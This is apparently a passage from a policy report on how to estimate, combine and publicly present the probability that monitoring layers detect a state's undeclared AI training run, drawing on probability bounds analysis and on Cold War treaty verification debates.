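Two algebraically equal formulas can give different results when their inputs are ranges. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) warn that a range that appears twice in a formula can add its uncertainty twice. For two independent layers, a + b − ab equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With the ranges for power monitoring and inspection, calculating the first formula term by term gives −2% to 158%, which is impossible for a probability, while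 the second gives 58% to 98%.

If nobody knows how the layers depend on one another, the Fréchet bounds still limit the result. Let a, b and c be the three detection probabilities. The chance that at least one layer detects the violation can't be lower than the chance that any particular one does. It also can't exceed the sum of the three, because adding them counts more than once the cases that several layers detect. No probability exceeds 1, so:

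max(a, b, c) ≤ D ≤ min(1, a + b + c)

The low ends give a lower bound of 40%. The high ends add up to 2.4, so the upper bound is 100%. D is 40% if inspection detects everything that the other two layers detect, and it can reach 100% if each layer detects what the others miss.

Knowing the direction of the dependence still leaves a wide range. Ferson and colleagues show that if two events can only be positively dependent, the chance of at least one is no higher than under independence. Extending that result to three layers narrows the range only to 40–99%. Positive dependence is plausible, since a state skilled enough to beat one layer is probably good at beating others. But evading one layer may also expose the state to another. For example, technicians who open servers to defeat attestation give inspectors more to find.

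If an analyst has some idea of the strength of the dependence, a correlation can represent it. For two layers with miss probabilities m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of r, the chance that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If power monitoring detects 55% of violations and inspection detects 65%, the two together detect 84% when r is zero, 80% when it is 0.2 and 72% when it is 0.5. The correlation r cannot exceed 0.81 here because the layers miss violations at different rates.

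### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one weakness or event that defeats several layers at once. Engineering examples include fires, floods and parts from the same factory. Ferson and colleagues cite an earlier handbook's finding that such failures often matter more than random faults in separate components. In a data centre, the common cause might be a stolen key that signs both chip reports and meter readings, or an official who leaks inspection dates to staff, who can then pause the run.

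Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers for AI as "largely independent", meaning that each could verify compliance on its own. The layers' failures could still be correlated. For example, strong loyalty among the people who know about a violation could defeat both whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

Let s be the chance that a common cause defeats all three layers, and suppose that they are otherwise independent. Then:

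D = (1 − s)[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)]

If s is 10%, the range falls from 66–99% to 60–89%. Adding more layers with the same weakness cannot raise D above 90%. A fourth layer that detects half of violations raises the range to 75–90% if it shares the weakness, and to 80–95% if it does not. If the common cause defeats only attestation and power monitoring, inspection still works, and the range for the original three layers is 64–98%.

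These figures assume that the original ranges left out the common cause. If the ranges already included it, applying the formula counts it twice. In that case, the estimator should first divide each layer's probability by 1 − s to get its value when the common cause is absent. Applying the formula then gives 64–90%. The inputs must also be consistent, since anyone who thinks that inspection might detect 90% of violations, common causes included, can't also believe that a common cause defeats it more than 10% of the time.

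### Imprecise probabilities and probability boxes

A range such as 40–90% does not specify which values inside it are more likely. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a person's belief as a set of probability functions instead of one. The standard way to update such a set, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update every function in it on the new evidence. *Imprecise Probabilities* also warns that a summary range leaves information out. For example, the ranges for detection by inspection (40–90%) and a miss (10–60%) do not by themselves show that the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

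A probability box does the same for a quantity that can take many values, such as the day on which a layer detects the run. It consists of two curves that enclose every cumulative distribution the analyst considers possible. If power monitoring has a constant but unknown detection rate, its range of 30–80% by day 90 gives these limits:

| Detection by | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 11% | 42% |
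| Day 60 | 21% | 66% |
| Day 90 | 30% | 80% |

The second row applies to a verifier who needs 30 days for follow-up. The detection rate may also fall over time, as it did in the power meter simulations. More of the detections would then come early, so the upper curve would have to be higher at days 30 and 60.

### Choosing without a single number

Robust decision making looks for an option that gives acceptable results under every plausible assumption, instead of the best result under one estimate. Suppose that a state is certain to cheat. Another government values an agreement at +10 if the verifier detects the violation and −10 if it does not, while refusing to sign is worth 0. Signing is worth:

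10D − 10(1 − D) = 20D − 10

This is positive if D exceeds 50%. If the layers are independent, D is at least 66%, so the government should sign wherever in the range the truth lies. If their dependence is unknown, signing could be worth anything from −2 to +10, and the answer depends on the decision rule:

- Choosing the option with the best worst case means refusing.
- Using the midpoint of the range, 70%, means signing.
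- Maximality allows either. This rule, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces to Sen (1970), prefers one option only if it is better under every probability in the set.

The government could also improve the option by making signing conditional on one layer that detects at least half of violations by itself. The lower bound on the combined detection probability then rises to 50%, however the layers depend on each other, and the expected value of signing can't be negative.

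In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) thinks this lack of a clear answer is a fatal fault. He imagines someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. They are offered a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and immediately afterwards a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one, because the first is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. Someone with the wide range may regard each bet as optional and reject both, giving up the guaranteed $5.

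A verifier could make the same mistake with its budget. Suppose one safeguard has a net benefit of $15 million if the state attacks the power meter and a net loss of $10 million if it attacks attestation, while another does the reverse. Officials who consider them one at a time may reject each as unproven, even though buying both would bring a net benefit of $5 million whichever one the state attacks.

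Elga considers stricter rules, such as using the midpoint, but argues that they defeat the purpose of a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to show that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his case. Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who insists that rejecting both bets can be rational.

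His claim also covers only perfectly rational agents. He says that his argument does not count against theories about how less-than-ideal agents should act, a group that surely includes government officials. He also does not claim that evidence supports only one probability, so two governments could still hold different precise figures. For verification, his example is a good reason to judge related purchases together, but it does little to justify replacing a range of 40–100% with a single figure of 70%.

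### Which trial to buy

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain input has the most influence on the result. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers*, find that some traditional methods carry over directly to ranges and probability boxes. A simple one is to suppose that a perfect trial has fixed one input at its midpoint, then see how much the combined range shrinks:

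| What the trial settles | Range if the layers are independent | Range if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66–99% | 40–100% |
| Attestation detects 45% | 77–99% | 45–100% |
| Power monitoring detects 55% | 78–99% | 55–100% |
| Inspection detects 65% | 80–98% | 65–100% |

Inspection matters most in both columns, even though all three ranges are equally wide. If the layers are independent, a change in one layer affects only the violations that the other two miss. Attestation and power monitoring together miss more than any other pair, so inspection has the most left to catch.

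Common causes of failure can matter even more than uncertainty about a single layer. With every layer at its midpoint and no common cause, the overall detection probability D is 91%. Raising s, the probability that a common cause defeats every layer, from zero to 30% lowers D to 64%. That is a change of 27 points, while moving inspection across its whole range changes D by only 12 points. If s is that uncertain, the best thing to fund is a trial in which one red team attacks all the layers together, because separate trials can't show whether the layers fail together.

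A trial is worth paying for only if a plausible result would change a decision. In the signing example, the government needs a detection probability of 50%. If the layers' dependence is unknown, showing that any one layer reaches 50% by itself is enough. Inspection is again the best candidate, since four fifths of its range lies above 50%, compared with three fifths for power monitoring and two fifths for attestation. This choice treats the values in each range as equally likely, but a wrong guess would only waste a trial.

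### How much detection deters

The signing example assumed that the state would cheat anyway. If detection can deter it, the figure needed depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. Let G be its gain from undetected cheating and L its loss if caught, both compared with compliance. The expected result of cheating is (1 − D)G − DL, which is negative when:

D > G / (G + L)

The break-even detection probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, the verifier needs a detection probability above 50%. If the penalty is three times the gain, it needs one above 25%.

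The formula assumes that a state loses the gain if it is caught. If it keeps the gain and incurs the penalty, the threshold is G/L, the condition used earlier for a state that knows its own layers. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5, the threshold is 38% if detection removes the gain and 60% if it doesn't. An early finding that stops a training run therefore deters more than one that arrives after the model is finished.

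*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) develops a similar idea in cryptography, for parties who want to calculate something together without revealing their private data to one another. Older methods assumed either that everyone would follow the rules while trying to learn extra information, which offers weak protection, or that anyone might cheat in any way, which takes a great deal of computation to prevent. Aumann and Lindell propose a covert adversary, who will cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Their methods guarantee that the honest party detects an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a chosen value called the deterrence factor.

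One of their methods resembles random inspection. A party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. If one of ten copies is false, it has a 10% chance of being the unopened one. Together with a second check, ten copies give an ε of about 90%, and three give 50%. The 50% version is less efficient by only a constant factor than a well-known method that assumes everyone follows the rules.

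Aumann and Lindell state that cheating can still succeed and that some parties may accept the risk of being caught. They distinguish between a cheater who keeps what it learned even if caught and one who learns nothing if caught, and compare the first to a bank robber who may keep the money. A later paper, *Calling Out Cheaters*, adds a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and can't be forged to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that public exposure would make even a small ε sufficient. Exposure increases L in the break-even formula.

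The argument also applies to AI agreements, but without the guarantee. Aumann and Lindell can prove a value for ε from the design of their method and standard cryptographic assumptions, but nobody can do that for a power meter in a building the inspected state controls. Their work explains why a verifier may not need near-certain detection, but we can't use it to show that a particular set of layers reaches 50%.

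### Gan's agreement model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Either can secretly advance, which Gan calls a breakout. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both race.

Gan's example assigns 1 point to a country's survival and 4 to strategic control, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs to one country are:

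| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Compared with mutual restraint, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 from a detected one. The break-even detection probability is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. At that level, a country gains nothing on average by cheating, although a breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time.

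Those payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. Doubling the value of control to 8 makes the gain and the penalty both 2.1 and raises the break-even figure to 50%. The break-even figure stays below 70% in this example however high the value of control, because a country that values control highly also has more to lose in a race.

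The threat to restart must also be credible. When Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with those from the paper's simulations, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than restart, so a country caught advancing would face no penalty and no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months.

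The model leaves out false findings, which weaken deterrence because a compliant country may suffer the penalty too. If a compliant country faces a chance f of a false finding that triggers a race, the threshold becomes:

D > (G + fL) / (G + L)

With f at 10%, the figure in Gan's example rises from 32% to 39%.

The 32% applies to the 12 months that the less advanced country would need to catch up. Reaching it takes about 0.032 findings a month, a rate that would give only a 9% chance of detecting a breakout within 90 days. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 5.7 months after two years, and the verifier then needs findings at about twice the rate. In the example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than either country gains from cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling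 it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

A government may not accept a 68% chance that an attempted breakout would succeed, since deterrence could fail. Limiting that chance to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. The most monitoring that the countries in Gan's example would pay for gives only a 49% chance of detection over the first 12 months.

### When a wide range settles the decision

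The estimator can now compare each range with several requirements, taking them all to apply to detection within the 90 days of the example case:

| Detection needed | Dependence unknown, 40–100% | Independent except for a 10% common cause, 60–89% | Independent, 66–99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, Gan's example | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 50%, control worth twice as much | Unsettled | Enough | Enough |
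| 70%, the limit as control becomes more valuable | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 90%, to stop nine breakouts in ten | Unsettled | Not enough | Unsettled |

With Gan's payoffs, the decision is the same across even the widest range, so another trial could improve it only by showing that the range was wrong. A range can also rule out an agreement, as the 10% common cause does for a government that requires a 90% chance of detection.

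When the whole range lies above the threshold, even a state that knows the true detection probability has no reason to cheat. But if the common cause had a 30% chance instead of 10%, and the dependence between the layers was otherwise unknown, the lowest value of D would be 0.7 × 40%, or 28%. A state that knew D was that low could profit from cheating.

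## How detection estimates are disputed in treaty ratification

In Gan's model, each government can calculate the detection probability it needs. In real ratification debates, politicians rarely agree on that number, and they often also dispute the estimate of the probability that monitoring would achieve. Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, the technical work of finding out what the other side is doing, from verification. Monitoring estimates give the chance of seeing a particular violation, while verification is the decision about whether that chance is high enough. The Defense Science Board calls verification "principally the political judgment" to which monitoring contributes.

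Evidence still limits that judgement. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that instruments have detection limits, false alarms have measurable rates and evasion has costs. But two people who accept all those figures can disagree about how much risk to take.

### Adequate and effective verification

In the 1970s, American governments asked for "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained in 1979 that this meant identifying any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes this as a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection.

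The usual definition of "effective" comes from Senate testimony by Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes the testimony. It required the United States to detect any violation that broke the limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This is close to Brown's definition of "adequate", so in practice the two standards differed mostly in the use of inspectors. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

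Nitze's definition requires detection before the violation ends, early enough for other governments to respond. The verifier therefore has to subtract their response time from the time available for detection, as it does with the time for follow-up. If governments need 60 days to stop the 90-day run in the example case, only findings in its first 30 days come soon enough. At a constant detection rate, a 60% chance of a finding by day 90 means a 26% chance by day 30.

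### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted seven, down from 20 in 1960, and critics in Congress attacked each reduction as a concession. The United States argued that it needed inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union objected, correctly, that inspectors could spy.

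A simple calculation shows how much the four extra inspections might have improved the chance of detecting a secret test. Suppose seismographs record 100 unidentified events in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random. Three inspections have a 27% chance of including at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 3% and 7%. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, so their real chances were probably better. But the calculation can't establish how many inspections are enough, and Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty.

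The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) says the parties verified the treaty only with national technical means, which are a state's own intelligence systems, such as satellites and radiation sensors.

### SALT II and the listening posts in Iran

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers and allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. American analysts used telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, to tell a new type from a modified old one. Two listening posts in northern Iran had been well placed to pick up these signals, but the United States lost both posts in the Iranian revolution a few months before the signing.

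Officials gave very different estimates of how long the damage would last. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, reportedly told senators that it would take until 1984 to replace everything the posts had provided. Brown said about a year would be enough. The estimates were compatible, since Turner was describing full replacement and Brown was describing what the treaty required. But critics could present them as a contradiction.

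Senator John Glenn, a Democrat and former astronaut, led the criticism on this point, arguing that the Senate should not approve limits before the United States could verify them. The administration replied that a new missile needs many test flights, which would give other sensors many chances to observe it. It also argued that the treaty banned the encryption of telemetry needed for verification, while without a treaty the Soviet Union could encrypt all its telemetry.

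The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six, with Glenn against. The full Senate never voted, because Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Mayhew and colleagues note that both sides said they would observe the limits as long as the other did.

### Rival counts of SS-20 missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. Senators wanted to know how many SS-20s existed, since any beyond the declared number might stay hidden. A declassified file, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), contains a *New York City Tribune* story, based on unnamed sources, that gives the rival counts.

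| Source of the count | SS-20 missiles | Left over if the Soviet Union destroyed 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet declaration | 650 | None |
| CIA and State Department | 700 | 50 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate | 950 | 300 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000–1,200 | 350–550 |

None of the American figures was a direct count. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 missiles and revised this to 700 after the Soviet declaration embarrassed them, so their new figure was not an independent check on the declaration. The Pentagon's higher figures assumed at least one spare missile for every launcher. The draft estimate of 950 was a compromise that more than half of the analysts in the working group could accept.

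According to the same story, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed the DIA's director to lower his number, and he refused because no new intelligence justified a change. A note in CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) gave the agency's director answers in case Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, questioned its "competence and objectivity".

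Helms accused the Soviet Union of hiding between 165 and 300 missiles. An opinion article in the CIA file made the stronger argument that a small mobile missile fits under any roof, so even careful inspection of the agreed sites would not show whether missiles were hidden elsewhere. It added that the United States had caught the Soviet Union breaking earlier treaties but had failed to make it comply.

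Nitze conceded in a speech that nobody could guarantee the Soviet Union would not hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of that, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. He argued instead that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed. Verification therefore had to detect a usable force rather than a single missile. One weak point was the SS-25, a similar but larger missile that the treaty permitted and that could have hidden the presence of SS-20s. To reduce this risk, the treaty let the United States demand, six times a year for three years, that the Soviet Union display the missiles at an SS-25 base to American satellites.

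The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, and Hafemeister's extracts from the government's 1993 compliance report list several minor violations but no hidden SS-20 force. This supports the lower counts but does not prove them, because a well-hidden force would not be on the list. The United States did miss 72 shorter-range SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria until 1990, when East Germany announced it was destroying its share. American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly to avoid discussing missiles they shared with West Germany.

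### The test ban in the Senate in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but no network can detect the smallest ones. Shortly before the Senate vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Opponents led by Senators Jon Kyl and Jesse Helms argued that an experienced nuclear power could learn something useful from such tests and could hide larger ones in underground cavities, while the United States would obey the treaty and give up testing altogether.

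President Clinton's administration answered that tests too small to detect would not threaten American security, and that the treaty would add monitoring stations and the right to request inspections. Both sides relied on real science, but it did not determine which risk to accept. Daley observes that, in the debate over cavities, opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences if it failed.

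The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate and received 48, with 51 against. Many senators also doubted that the United States could maintain its own weapons without testing them, so the vote was not a clear verdict on monitoring. Three years later, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that a state could not confidently hide an explosion above one or two kilotons, even by setting it off in an underground cavity.

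### New START in 2010

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, with 18 inspections a year. Intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of how well they could monitor it. After reading the intelligence, Senator Christopher Bond, the Republican vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit. The ten yearly inspections that counted warheads on missiles would sample only 2% to 3% of the Russian force. He argued that even finding a missile with more warheads than declared would not prove that the total exceeded 1,550.

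Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told senators that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating on New START, because American forces would survive and could respond. Supporters added that inspections had stopped when the previous treaty expired in December 2009 and would not resume if the Senate rejected the new one.

The sampling figure makes inspections sound less effective than they are. If Russia has 400 missiles and secretly adds warheads to 40 of them, ten random inspections a year have a 66% chance of including at least one of them in the first year and an 88% chance over two years. If Russia alters only four missiles, the chance in one year is 10%. Bond was right that inspectors would miss most small violations, but Gates's standard did not require them to catch those. Bond's point about the total is harder to answer, because an overloaded missile would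 only be a sign that needed follow-up.

The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying. The 2010 monitoring estimate had depended on access that Russia could withdraw.

### Arguments that recur

Opponents can always demand certainty, which no monitoring system provides. Even partly meeting that demand requires more intrusive access. Daley describes a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restriction leaves more uncertainty, and domestic critics use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all came after weaker ones, so insisting on a complete system at the start may mean never getting one. Some objections will still expose real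 defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement. One way to tell them apart is to ask objectors, before a trial, what result they would accept.

Choosing the hardest scenario is easier to defend, since a cheater would choose it too. A 1977 amendment to American law required official verification reports to assume that the other side would conceal its violations. The argument becomes misleading when a critic counts the advantages of concealment but ignores its limits. For example, a critic could answer an estimate for 10,000 chips by describing 100 chips in a shipping container, which a verifier would probably miss. But at the same efficiency, those 100 chips would need about 25 years to match the 90-day run on 10,000 chips.

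A treaty's supporters and opponents each quote the end of a range that suits them. In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the Soviet count of SS-20 missiles, while Senator Jesse Helms relied on a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate. If an analyst publishes a combined detection probability of 40% to 100%, a supporter can truthfully say "up to 100%" and an opponent "as low as 40%".

Classified estimates cause a further problem when politicians treat them as settled. In 1999 and 2010, most people learned the intelligence agencies' conclusions from leaks or from senators who had read them, and could not examine the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions matter, as the SS-20 dispute shows, because the CIA and the DIA both had secret intelligence and their estimates still differed by 300 to 500 missiles.

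### Doubts about AI limits in 2026

The same kind of debate has begun over AI, before any agreement exists to ratify. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on 17 September that top American officials doubted whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who contrasted China with the Soviet Union in a television interview: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The article also cites a Chinese account linked to state media, which said that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies.

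Sacks makes a judgement about verification without giving a monitoring estimate. He doesn't specify a violation, size or deadline. He may well be right about small hidden groups of chips, but his claim is much harder to defend for a hidden site with 100,000 chips. His comparison also omits the fact that critics once called mobile Soviet missiles impossible to verify.

At their summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Reporting incidents requires much less verification than limiting development. But the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification.

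### Writing an estimate for publication

An estimate is easier to defend in such a debate if readers can see what it covers and who disagrees with it. The table shows a possible format, using the example case and illustrative values from earlier calculations.

| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Specification | An undeclared 90-day training run on 10,000 H100-class chips in a declared data centre, by a government that controls the site. Detection means a finding that convinces other governments before the run ends. |
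| Range | 40–100% if nobody knows how the layers depend on each other. 60–89% if they are independent apart from a 10% chance of a common-cause failure. |
| False alarms | A 14% chance of at least one a year, if each of three layers independently has a 5% chance. |
| Dissent | The attacker's median for chip attestation is 10%, below the published range of 20–70%. The designer's is 70%. |
| Evidence for attestation | Published breaks of similar hardware, and expert judgement. No trials against a state. |
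| Evidence for power monitoring | Simulations by one research group. No full-scale trial of a disguised run. |
| Evidence for inspection | Experience with nuclear inspections. No trials with AI chips. |
| What would change it | A new attack on the chips, a better disguise from a second team, a trial of all the layers together, or any loss of access for inspectors. |
| Date | The day of the estimate, the hardware and software versions covered, and the date of the next review. |

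Specifying which violation an estimate covers makes it harder for critics to dispute the estimate by citing a different violation. A critic who points to 100 chips in a container, for example, is describing a violation that needs its own estimate. If that violation matters, the analyst should also publish an estimate for it, along with how much computing power it would provide.

The dissent should be reported with its effect on the result. If the attacker is right about attestation, the 60% falls to 56%, and the lower limit stays at 40% because it comes from inspection. A senator who quotes the attacker's 10% would then have to explain why such a small change should decide the vote. Leaving the dissent out is riskier. In 1987, six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's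 technical lead on testing and one of the doubters, recalls that President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Anyone who heard only that word could not know that half the agencies disagreed. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after joint measurements had settled the question of Soviet geology.

If secret evidence, such as an informant's report, changes the range, the estimate should give the range with and without it, so that readers can see how much depends on evidence they cannot check. Each agency should also sign its own figures before negotiators or ministers see them, which would make pressure like that on the DIA's director easier to detect.

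Officials who recommend an agreement should keep the word "verifiable" out of the detection estimate and use it in a separate statement that names the smallest violation that matters, the detection probability they require and the time they need to respond. Critics can then dispute the requirement without disputing the estimate.
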